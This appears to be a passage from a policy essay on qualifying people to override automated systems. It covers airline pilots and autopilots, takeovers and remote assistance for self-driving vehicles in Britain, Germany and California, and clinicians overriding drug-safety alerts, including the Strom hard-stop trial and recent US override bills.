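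The type-rating test has changed less than the training. Under the FAA's 2019 standard, pilots must recover at the first sign of a stall, not from a full one. The standard does forbid examiners from requiring pilots to hold height during the recovery. A badly chosen pass criterion can teach a dangerous habit. Examiners used to reward pilots for losing as little height as possible, which encouraged them to keep the nose up when they needed to lower it.

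A simulator that does not behave like the real aircraft can also teach the wrong response. Many simulators could not imitate a full stall accurately, so the FAA had to set new standards for them before airlines could teach the recovery. According to Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'*, the European regulator is overhauling its simulator rules to match training tasks to what each device can do.

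### Atlas Air flight 3591

In the Atlas Air crash, the automation had not failed. On 23 February 2019, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon was descending towards Houston on autopilot, with the first officer flying and the captain monitoring. According to *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the first officer's wrist or watch probably touched a switch for the "go-around" mode after the aircraft entered light turbulence. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing and climb away.

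| Seconds after the switch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 6,300 feet, the automation begins to add thrust and raise the nose |
| 5 to 6 | The first officer, in all likelihood, retracts the speedbrakes and starts pushing the nose down |
| 13 | The first officer says "oh", then "whoa" |
| 15 | The captain starts pulling back, without announcing that he is taking control |
| 20 | The first officer exclaims "stall", although the aircraft is nowhere near one |
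| 25 | The captain asks, "what's goin' on?" |
| 28 | A third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, shouts "pull up", and both pilots probably do |
| 32 | The aircraft hits a marsh, killing all three |

The first officer probably experienced an illusion. The inner ear cannot distinguish acceleration from a backward tilt, so in cloud a burst of thrust can feel like the nose rising steeply. The first officer evidently did not take in the instruments, which showed otherwise. The captain was setting up the approach and talking to a controller, and noticed the problem late. For about ten seconds the two pilots worked against each other on the controls.

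Neither pilot had wanted the climb, so some override was right, and the airline's procedure called for disconnecting the automation. But the automation, left alone, would have flown the aircraft away from the ground. The first officer sensed a real change, but responded by putting the aircraft in a far worse situation. A test that only counted detected errors would have scored this as a success. The captain also needed to be able to take control from another person, a skill that tests of automation may not cover. Broderick's *New FAA Guidance Seeks To Unify Pilot Competencies* describes draft FAA guidance that treats monitoring, managing automation and flying by hand as inseparable parts of controlling the aircraft's path.

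The first officer had failed the practical test for the 767 on 22 September 2017. The examiner saw poor situational awareness and a tendency to do something inappropriate, such as pushing the wrong button, when action seemed necessary. He had one remedial session on 25 September and passed the next day. In July 2018, seven months before the crash, assessors graded him satisfactory on unusual attitudes, upset recovery and a take-off stall. This showed that he could carry out a rehearsed recovery, but not that he could recognise whether he needed one. An examiner at Mesa Airlines, his previous employer, told investigators that he performed some expected tasks well but became extremely flustered when something unexpected happened, and would start pressing buttons without thinking.

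Retests make a weak candidate more likely to qualify. Suppose someone below the standard has a 30 per cent chance of passing each attempt. With two independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 51 per cent, and with three it is 66 per cent. Banning retests would be unfair to good candidates who have a bad day. But a certificate shows only that the person eventually passed, so an employer also needs to know about any failed attempts to judge how much the pass means.

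### Sharing the records of failed training

Atlas did not have the full record. The first officer had left two airlines, in 2011 and 2012, without completing initial training, and disclosed neither job. At the time, an employer or its agent requested records from each former employer the applicant listed, so an applicant could hide an airline's records by leaving it off the list. The law also required applicants to list only their employers from the previous five years, which covered the second job but not the first.

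Atlas did receive one warning about the first officer, who had tried and failed to become a captain at Mesa in May 2017. In the records it supplied, Mesa wrote only that he was "returning to FO" (first officer), and neither the agent who collected them nor Atlas's human resources staff understood what that meant. The records also arrived after he had begun simulator training. Atlas has since had flight staff review every applicant's records, an inexpensive change that might have caught the failed promotion.

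Congress had told the FAA in 2010 to create an electronic database of pilots' records, and the agency missed a later deadline of April 2017. The NTSB concluded that a working database would have given employers relevant information about the first officer, and it listed the delay as a contributing cause of the crash. It asked the FAA to include records of training that a pilot started but did not finish, and to let employers search by the pilot's certificate number so that pilots could not hide a job by leaving it out. The FAA issued the final rule in 2021, and the database fully replaced the old system in 2024.

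It is harder to say how much the database will improve hiring. The NTSB does not claim to know what Atlas would have decided with the full history. It lists ten earlier accidents, from 1987 to 2017, that led it to recommend better screening or monitoring of pilots with training problems. But the list covers only accidents, so it can't be used to estimate how many pilots with similar records have flown safely for decades. Airlines therefore have good reason to ask about a past failure, but little reason to reject an applicant automatically because of it.

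### Testing people who know a test is coming

Pilots usually know which emergencies a check will contain. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard training list, once in the familiar way and once unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike in the familiar version, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected. According to the NTSB, response times averaged about 8 seconds and ranged from 2 to 18. A pilot who took 18 seconds would have used more than half the time the Atlas crew had.

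Examiners could therefore hide some failures in otherwise ordinary simulator flights. They should also include false alarms and harmless mode changes, where the best response is to do little, because the crews of both lost aircraft did too much too soon. Pilots would still know they were in a simulator, where they are safe and failures are common, so even a good score would probably overstate how well they would react in the air.

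A single session also contains too few surprises to measure anyone accurately. Suppose an airline wants pilots who handle 90 per cent of surprises correctly, and a session contains three. A pilot who meets that standard will get all three right 73 per cent of the time, but one who handles only 70 per cent correctly will still do so 34 per cent of the time. Over ten sessions, the better pilot will handle about 27 of 30 correctly and the weaker one about 21, a much clearer difference. Airlines already test pilots repeatedly, partly because hand-flying skill fades, so they could build such a record by keeping the detailed results and passing them on when a pilot changes jobs.

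Some emergencies may leave even good pilots too little time to react. The US military has fitted some fighters with a system that takes control and pulls up when the plane is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several aircraft. After the Atlas crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene experts to study whether airliners could use something similar. Airliners are heavier and less agile, so the system would have to act earlier, when a pilot might still be about to recover unaided, and it too would need a low false override rate.

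## Deciding who may take over from a self-driving vehicle

Unlike an airline passenger, someone riding in a self-driving car may be sitting at the controls, with nothing to do until the car asks for help or seems to be going wrong. Other people can intervene from far away. A *remote driver* steers and brakes over a data link. A *remote assistant* leaves the driving to the car but can advise it, give it a new goal or approve a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.

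The person in the seat and the remote driver both carry out takeovers, so both need to be able to drive. A remote assistant makes a rejection by refusing a manoeuvre and a substitution by sending the car another way. Assistants never steer, but they can send a car somewhere it should not go, and they may know nothing about the scene until a request appears on their screen.

### When the car asks for help

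Britain's approach comes largely from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The report calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. A *transition demand* is the car's alert for that person to take over, for instance because the motorway is about to end.

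A user-in-charge does not have to watch the road. The Law Commissions concluded that a car that needs its user to monitor it is not self-driving. They also concluded that users need not respond to anything, even a burst tyre, unless the car issues a transition demand. Under German law, drivers of cars that can hand back control must take over both when the car demands it and when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope.

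Someone who has been answering emails for forty minutes will not know about the motorcycle in the next lane. The Law Commissions therefore wanted a demand to take over driving to be clear, to engage more than one of the senses, and to leave enough time to understand the situation. They also had to consider what happens if the user never responds because they are asleep or have fainted.

Parliament adopted most of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. After demanding that the user-in-charge take over, a car must keep driving safely while it waits for a response, and must deal with the situation safely if none comes. Users are generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but they lose that protection once the time to take over has run out. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

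UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Except after a severe failure, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a demand to take over before it starts slowing to a stop.

If a car can safely handle a takeover request that goes unanswered, its safety does not depend on anyone being good at taking over. In that respect it resembles the reactors that do not rely on their operators. The important difference is that a person in the driving seat can still grab the wheel without being prompted.

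### Interventions the car did not ask for

The Law Commissions used the term "dangerous interventions" for takeovers that were likely to do harm. Among other measures, they recommended that a user-in-charge be qualified and fit to drive, which rules out people who have no licence or are drunk. They also proposed design features to prevent unwitting takeovers, for example by a sleeping user whose knee knocks the steering wheel. These features included checking where the user is looking and ignoring slight pressure on the controls.

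Under Regulation 157, a driver must turn the wheel with a certain force for a certain time to override the system's steering. The threshold depends partly on whether the driver seems attentive, which the car detects from signs such as whether the driver's eyes are on the road or the mirrors. Overriding the system's control of speed is easier, because the driver only has to brake harder than the system does. This difference is sensible, since braking is closer to stopping the car and usually takes less skill than steering.

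These checks test whether the driver is paying attention and intends to take over, but not whether the driver has the skill to do so. Suppose a driver sees a carrier bag blow across the motorway, mistakes it for an animal and swerves. The driver is looking straight ahead and turns the wheel firmly, so the takeover passes both checks, even if there is a lorry in the next lane. As a last defence, Regulation 157 lets the car weaken or suppress the driver's input if it is about to cause a collision, but this protection depends on how well the car detects the lorry.

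Beyond that, the only qualification required is an ordinary driving licence. A driving test shows that someone could once drive a car they already controlled, but it does not require them to take control at 110 km/h after half an hour of doing something else.

### A special licence for automated cars

Pilots need a type rating for each kind of airliner, so it seems natural to require an extra qualification for drivers of self-driving vehicles too. Nevada was early to do this, with a 2011 law that required its motor vehicle department to create a driving licence endorsement for people who operate autonomous vehicles. The law set few requirements for the endorsement, which had to recognise that nobody needs to drive such a vehicle actively, and this made it closer to a registration than a test of takeover skill.

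Florida decided in 2012 that an ordinary licence was enough. By 2017 Nevada itself allowed fully autonomous vehicles without a human operator, so those vehicles had no driver who would need a licence endorsement.

There is some evidence that drivers can be taught to take over from an automated car. Researchers at the University of Nottingham had 49 experienced drivers use a simulated automated car for half an hour a day over five days. Just after taking back control, the drivers often wandered in their lane and varied their speed, but they improved during the week. In a later experiment, the team taught some drivers a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover". These drivers checked their surroundings more thoroughly before taking control than drivers who received only operating instructions.

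Both experiments measured how people respond when the car asks them to drive. To earn an endorsement, drivers would also need to show that they can tell when *not* to take over, which a routine for taking control well does not teach. As with pilots, the test would have to include false alarms, such as a car that brakes late but hard enough to stop in time.

I expect a compulsory endorsement to bring only a small benefit for cars that meet the British definition of self-driving, because they can stay safe without anyone taking over.

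 The case is much stronger where a car does depend on the person in the seat, as it does during testing.

California already has something like an endorsement for people who test self-driving cars. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), require each test driver to hold an individual permit, monitor the road and the car, and be able to take over immediately. The manufacturer must train test drivers in the system's limits and have them practice recovering from hazardous situations. Training does not guarantee attention, however. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its test driver was looking at a phone.

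Manufacturers used to report every time a test driver switched off the automation. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped these reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions, which revealed little about safety. Manufacturers now report only takeovers that follow a system failure. The new reports give a clearer picture of the car's performance, but they leave out needless takeovers, so nobody can use them to estimate drivers' false override rate.

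### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany sets its highest formal qualification for someone who may never touch a steering wheel. Each driverless vehicle there has a *technical supervisor*, who can deactivate the automation and approve manoeuvres. Section 14 of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance usually shortened to AFGBV, lists what this person needs:

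- a degree or state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering
- successful completion of the manufacturer's training on the vehicle
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows they are reliable, with no more than three penalty points.

Supervisors may use helpers, who need at least three years' professional experience with vehicles or transport but do not need a degree. The manufacturer must train the helpers at least once a year, including on any major changes to the vehicle or its software. Each course ends with a practical test on handling simulated faults. Helpers who drive the vehicle manually or approve manoeuvres also need a matching licence.

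Section 14 does not require supervisors to take a yearly test. A supervisor could qualify with a degree from twenty years ago and one course, while a helper has to show every year that they can handle a fault. The helper's test is much closer to the skill an override requires.

The authorities enforce these conditions through the operator's permit to run vehicles in a particular area. The operator must report staff changes, and the authority must revoke the permit if the operator no longer meets the staffing requirements. An operator that uses an unqualified supervisor therefore risks losing its whole service in that area.

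Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objects to the degree requirement. Its 2026 paper, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, argues that a general degree does not prove that someone can work safely with a specific driving system, and that the requirement excludes capable people without measurably improving safety. Bitkom's members would save money if the requirement were dropped, and the paper offers no data on how staff without degrees perform. Still, its main point fits the evidence from other fields. Among the bail judges, a law degree did not predict who would override an algorithm well.

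Bitkom also wants to let a company act as technical supervisor and divide the duties among its staff. It points to Britain, where the Law Commissions recommended licensing the organisation that runs vehicles without a user-in-charge. That organisation would have to show professional competence and submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its operation is safe. Parliament included operator licensing in the 2024 Act.

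A company licence suits duties such as staffing and maintenance, which no individual controls. But a person still has to look at a camera image and notice a child behind a parked van. If Germany adopted Bitkom's proposal, it would still need something like the helpers' yearly test for the people who check the images. Germany has not adopted the proposal so far. Lawmakers amended the ordinance in May 2026, and section 14 still requires a natural person with one of the listed qualifications.

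Remote driving falls under separate rules, and Germany has allowed it on a trial basis since December 2025. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), a draft of those rules, required remote drivers to be at least 21, to have held a matching licence for three years and to have no more than three penalty points. They did not need an engineering qualification, but they had to complete training on the particular vehicle and show they could drive it safely. They could drive only one vehicle at a time.

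The training in the draft covers problems that ordinary drivers never meet, such as motion sickness from screens and the delay in the data link. The draft limits the total delay, from camera to screen and from controls back to car, to 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly three metres in that time, so a good driver who has not learned to allow for the delay will brake and steer too late.

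Under the ordinance, neither a remote driver nor a helper who approves a manoeuvre, such as driving around a skip, needs an engineering qualification. Only the technical supervisor does, which makes some sense because supervisors also have to judge whether a vehicle is fit to continue after it has stopped itself.

### California's remote drivers and assistants

An earlier rule in the California Code of Regulations left the skill of remote staff almost entirely to manufacturers, which trained their own remote operators and certified that the training was sufficient. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter rules on 28 April. The rules for testing separate the two remote roles.

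| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Performs some or all of the driving in real time | Gives advice or new goals, or tells the car to reach a safe stop |
| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle and held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no recent at-fault crash causing injury, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No specific requirement |
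| Training and assessment | By the manufacturer, for each type of driving task | By the manufacturer, for each type of request |
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |

The California DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too. Companies objected that assistants do not drive and that the permit exists mainly to let the state check driving records. The department accepted this, and added that assistants change jobs so often that individual permits would be a burden.

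That is a fair argument against this particular permit, since a clean driving record is little evidence that someone can read a confusing junction on a screen, but it is a weaker argument for treating the role as low-risk. In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco was driving itself when a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. It ran a red light, and a moped rider lost control and fell.

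Certifying assistants for each type of request is a good idea, and close to a system of tiers. Someone might qualify to confirm that a road is closed before they qualify to guide a car past a crash. But the state's rules require only that assessments allow a "sufficient evaluation" of whether a person is ready. They set no pass mark, do not require simulated faults and do not specify how often to repeat the assessment. Germany's yearly test for helpers is stricter on the last two points.

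The licence requirement may also be weaker than it seems. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the department accepts foreign driving licences, so remote staff can work from abroad. An assistant may have passed a driving test in a country with different signs and traffic on the other side of the road, and the manufacturer's training has to cover those differences.

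Skilled assistants are of little use if there are too few of them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Testing each assistant's skill would not have revealed that there were too few of them.

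California now requires companies to explain how they set the number of assistants available. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know what the vehicle is doing. Besides tests, a certification scheme for remote staff needs a rule of this kind and a drill in which hundreds of cars request help at once.

### Fewer takeovers, but a stop for every passenger

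Under the break-even rule, the case for letting a car's occupants steer weakens as the car's driving improves. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips with human driving on similar roads and found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, a record few passengers could improve on by taking the wheel.

Suppose a car meets 1,000 hazards and mishandles two, both of which would end in a crash. A person in the driving seat notices one of them and steers out of trouble, but also grabs the wheel during 10 of the 998 hazards that the car was handling well. If one in ten of those needless grabs causes a crash, the person prevents one crash and causes another. Suppose instead that the person can only order a controlled stop, which would have prevented the same crash, and that a needless stop causes a crash one time in a hundred. The person then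 prevents one crash and causes 0.1 on average. If the car improves and mishandles only one hazard in 1,000, and the person still notices half of its mistakes, steering does more harm than good, while stopping is still worthwhile.

Crash rates also leave out some reasons for stopping a car. A passenger may have chest pains, smell smoke or realise that the car is heading for the wrong hospital, all of which can happen while the car is driving perfectly. Many of the people who gain most from robotaxis, such as blind people, have no driving licence, so requiring a licence to stop the car would leave them less protected than other passengers.

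Stopping a car can itself be dangerous, for example if it halts on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. California therefore makes companies report whether an immobilised car was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. Outsiders can also abuse the power to stop a car, as activists did in 2023 when they disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. For most purposes, a passenger's button should therefore tell the car to pull over at the next safe place, as Waymo's does, and connect the passenger to a person who can help.

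Pulling over can be a mistake for a self-driving car. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Someone standing beside the car could have seen why it had to stay still. Emergency crews and remote staff need a way to hold a car in place, and California's rules require remote staff to have one.

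Restarting a self-driving vehicle should be harder than stopping it. Under the German ordinance, when a vehicle puts itself into its safest available state, the technical supervisor must find out why and whether this was necessary before letting it continue. If the cause was a defect, a person must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the operator must remove it at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the recorded data. An untrained passenger can safely have a stop button when someone with the supervisor's duty to investigate decides whether the journey resumes.

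## Tying the override to a professional licence: medicine

Germany expects the supervisor of a driverless vehicle to have an engineering qualification, and hospitals similarly rely on general qualifications. They usually treat a doctor's licence as sufficient authority to reject advice from a piece of software, and rarely test whether the doctor can tell when that software is wrong.

Hospitals do test narrower skills than the licence covers, though, and their way of doing so could be extended to AI.

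### Licences, credentials and privileges

In the United States, a state licence permits someone to practise a health profession and sets the *scope of practice*, the acts that members of the profession may perform. Registered nurses, for example, may assess patients and give treatment but generally may not prescribe drugs. A physician's licence is very broad. Psychiatrists and heart surgeons hold the same one, and it does not forbid a psychiatrist to perform heart surgery.

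Hospitals prevent this through two further steps. The first is *credentialing*, in which the hospital confirms a doctor's licence, training and work history. Federal law also requires the hospital to search the National Practitioner Data Bank, which holds records of malpractice payments and disciplinary action. The hospital then grants *privileges*, which are permissions to perform particular procedures or provide particular kinds of care there.

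The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires a period of focused review when a doctor receives a new privilege. A colleague may watch the doctor's first procedures, read the patients' records or set a simulated case. Afterwards the hospital keeps monitoring the doctor's results, and every two or three years it decides whether to renew the privileges.

Some privileges apply to a single machine. The arms of the da Vinci surgical robot copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. To use it, a surgeon typically needs the manufacturer's training, practice on a simulator, several supervised cases and privileges to perform the same operation without the robot. Each hospital decides how much practice and how many supervised cases to require.

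A Washington State case shows why experience with the operation is not enough. In 2008 a urologist used a surgical robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The urologist had done many of these operations by open surgery, but this was his first unsupervised one with the robot. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised new users to start with simple cases and avoid obese patients, and Taylor was obese. The surgeon switched to open surgery during the operation, and Taylor had serious complications. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's risks, partly because the hospital decides who may use it.

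The robot makes no decisions, so this privilege mainly certifies skill at operating a machine. But a surgeon must also know when to abandon the robot and finish by hand, which is close to a takeover. The privilege restricts only the use of the robot, so a surgeon who lacks it can still perform the operation in the older way.

Hospitals grant privileges to doctors and to others who treat patients independently, such as nurse practitioners. Bedside nurses such as Adam Hart and Melissa Beebe, who each doubted a sepsis alert, do not hold them. Hospitals instead check these nurses' competence task by task, for instance before they give chemotherapy.

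### When software objects to an order

The rules for clinical decision support software rely mostly on the professional's licence. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US federal law from 2016, exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be intended for health professionals and let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not depend mainly on the software. The exemption relies on professionals to catch the software's errors, but does not require evidence that they can.

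The most familiar form of decision support is the drug alert, which warns a doctor that a drug being ordered may interact badly with another the patient takes. A doctor who goes ahead anyway rejects the software's advice. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes soft stops, which only warn, from hard stops, which block the order. A "nearly hard stop" blocks the order unless the clinician justifies it by a deliberately inconvenient method. Getting past one is a safeguard bypass. Other hospitals use barriers between soft and hard stops. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes one at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, which required a password.

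| Barrier | What the clinician must do to go ahead | What this shows about the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Soft stop | Close the warning | Very little |
| Required reason | Choose or type a reason | Can give a reason, whether or not it is true |
| Password | Enter it | Has an authorised account and means to go ahead |
| Nearly hard stop | Call a pharmacist or senior colleague, for example | Has the time and determination to ask, and perhaps a good case |
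| Hard stop | Change the order | Nothing, since no override is possible |

None of these barriers tests whether the clinician is good at spotting wrong alerts. Calling a pharmacist comes closest, because it brings in a second person with relevant expertise, but the clinician has to decide that the call is worth making.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Clinicians in many hospitals override most drug safety alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found rates between 49 and 96 per cent in earlier studies. A common explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many unimportant warnings start to ignore them all.

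A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73 per cent of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the alert types studied, reviewers judged about 60 per cent of the overrides appropriate.

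Approval rates varied widely around that average. The reviewers approved 98 per cent of the overrides of duplicate-drug warnings, but only 2 per cent of the overrides of alerts that suggested a different drug because the patient's kidneys were weak. Clinicians with the same kinds of licence made both sets of overrides. A hospital could therefore remove most duplicate-drug warnings and make the kidney alerts harder to override without testing any clinicians.

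Overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate seem to be more dangerous to patients. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, judged 82 per cent of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 3 in every 100 appropriate overrides and about 17 in every 100 inappropriate ones.

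Asking for a reason is a weak check if nobody follows it up. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers still overrode about 60 per cent. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68 per cent appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the patients' records showed that this happened in only 43 of these cases.

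These studies cannot be used to measure how well clinicians decide when to override, because they leave out the alerts that clinicians accepted. Suppose clinicians override 60 of every 100 alerts, and reviewers approve 40 of those overrides. If every accepted alert was right, the clinicians had a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false override rate of 33 per cent. If half the accepted alerts were wrong, the hit rate was 67 per cent and the false override rate was 50 per cent. To assess its staff, a hospital also has to review a sample of accepted alerts.

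The studies also tend to group prescribers together, so they provide little basis for giving one profession more override power than another. A comparison would need to account for the different alerts each profession sees. A pharmacist who checks every order in the hospital will see far more trivial warnings than a surgeon, and may override more for that reason alone.

### The trial of a near-absolute block

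If clinicians override too many good alerts, an obvious remedy is to make overriding harder. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) explains that the team chose two drugs that can cause serious bleeding when taken together, warfarin (which prevents blood clots) and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

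Starting in August 2006, the team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to two groups. Most were residents (doctors still in training), and the rest were nurse practitioners. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs and told them of the risk, as was already normal practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the second order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

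Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy. They could also state on screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but they used this exemption for only seven alerts.

The block had a large effect on prescribing. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 per cent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 occasions in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

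The short ten-minute window may have biased the result in favour of the block, since a pharmacist's call could come after it ended. Giving up the order was also not always the right decision, because some patients need both drugs.

Four patients in the group with the block did not get treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it preventively. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months. The board had at first been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

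The trial cannot show whether the block did more good than harm. Clinicians reordered about 85 fewer times than they would have at the control group's rate, or about 21 fewer times for each delay. But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one patient in 13 had a delay. Strom and Schinnar point out that measuring the harm done by the drug combination would require examining the records of patients who received both drugs. Without that measurement, nobody can work out how many prevented reorders would offset the harm of one delay.

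The trial is still the most direct evidence of the harm a barrier to override can do. A barrier tends to lower both the false override rate and the hit rate, as does an instruction to override only when certain. The four patients needed somebody to override the block promptly, and nobody did. These clinicians had the formal authority to call the pharmacy, but the message may have made calling seem pointless or improper. It also told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic, without explaining what to do for a patient who needed both. Two of the four delays involved warfarin, too few to prove that the wording caused them.

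After the trial, the hospitals used a gentler approach in which a pharmacist called any doctor who ordered both drugs to discuss whether to change the prescription. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Because the pharmacist makes the call, a busy doctor with a good reason does not have to get past a computer block first.

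Strom's result is not typical of drug alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health also found a benefit. The review mentions only one other study with a harmful result, in which infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. So the case for warning clinicians is strong, and Strom's trial is mainly evidence against making warnings very hard to overrule.

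### A legal right to disagree

The Right to Override Act, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in October 2025, would require health employers to let licensed professionals override an AI system in a timely manner when they are acting within their scope of practice and judge the override appropriate for the patient. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who needed permission from "a supervisor who is three floors away".

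The bill would forbid employers to punish someone for such an override, whether by dismissal, a worse work schedule or loss of the right to admit patients. Fines could reach $76,987 for each violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Employers would have to train staff in how to override the system, when an override is appropriate and where the system is likely to fail, but they would not have to test whether staff had learned this.

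One clause of the bill could make a certification scheme harder to run. It would require employers to prohibit sharing data that shows how often a particular professional follows or overrides the software, except to inform a patient or in certain legal cases. This would protect nurses from managers who want to rank them by how often they follow the software, but it could also prevent the committee that grants privileges from learning who overrides well. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether passing records to a committee inside the same hospital would count. It expressly lets hospitals review the software's performance.

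The bill went to the Senate's health committee and has not become law. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first.

In 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of two related bills and vetoed the other. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the new law, AB 1979, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision support informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed professionals.

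The June version of the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against staff "based solely on" overriding the software or relying on it. Staff who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill also addressed the "liability sponge" problem. A hospital or developer could not have escaped liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override a faulty output broke the chain of responsibility, though hospitals could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault.

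The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill, while the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, joined hospitals and insurers in opposing it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026). The two professions had different things to gain because many nurses need a physician's approval to depart from an alert.

In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the opponents' main safety argument was that the bill would let staff override software without review or supervision and ignore information that could save a life. They warned that a hospital could be held liable if it used discipline or *peer review*, in which colleagues examine a clinician's work, to correct a bad override. They also objected to the cost. Hospitals would have had to document every system, including old ones that the rules did not fit, and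 hospitals serving poor patients could least afford this.

The first of these arguments has some force, because the studies of drug alerts show that licensed clinicians make many inappropriate overrides, and a hospital needs to be able to respond. But the June version kept the duty to meet the normal standard of care, so a hospital could apparently still have disciplined someone whose decision fell below it. The hard part would have been telling punishment for poor care from punishment for disobeying the software. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom raised this difficulty in his veto message, objecting that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The message did not discuss the liability provision.

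A panel of clinicians could decide such disputes instead, which would answer the governor's objection and still protect staff. Currently, the law recognises the value of a California nurse's judgement but gives a nurse in Beebe's position no new protection if her employer punishes her for using it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the bills Newsom signed but said there was still work to do on AI in health care.

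### What a licence shows about skill

All these bills treat a professional licence as the qualification for overriding AI. A licensed clinician has passed medical examinations, so they are much more likely than a layperson to know which treatment should replace a bad recommendation. A licensing board can also discipline them if they act recklessly.

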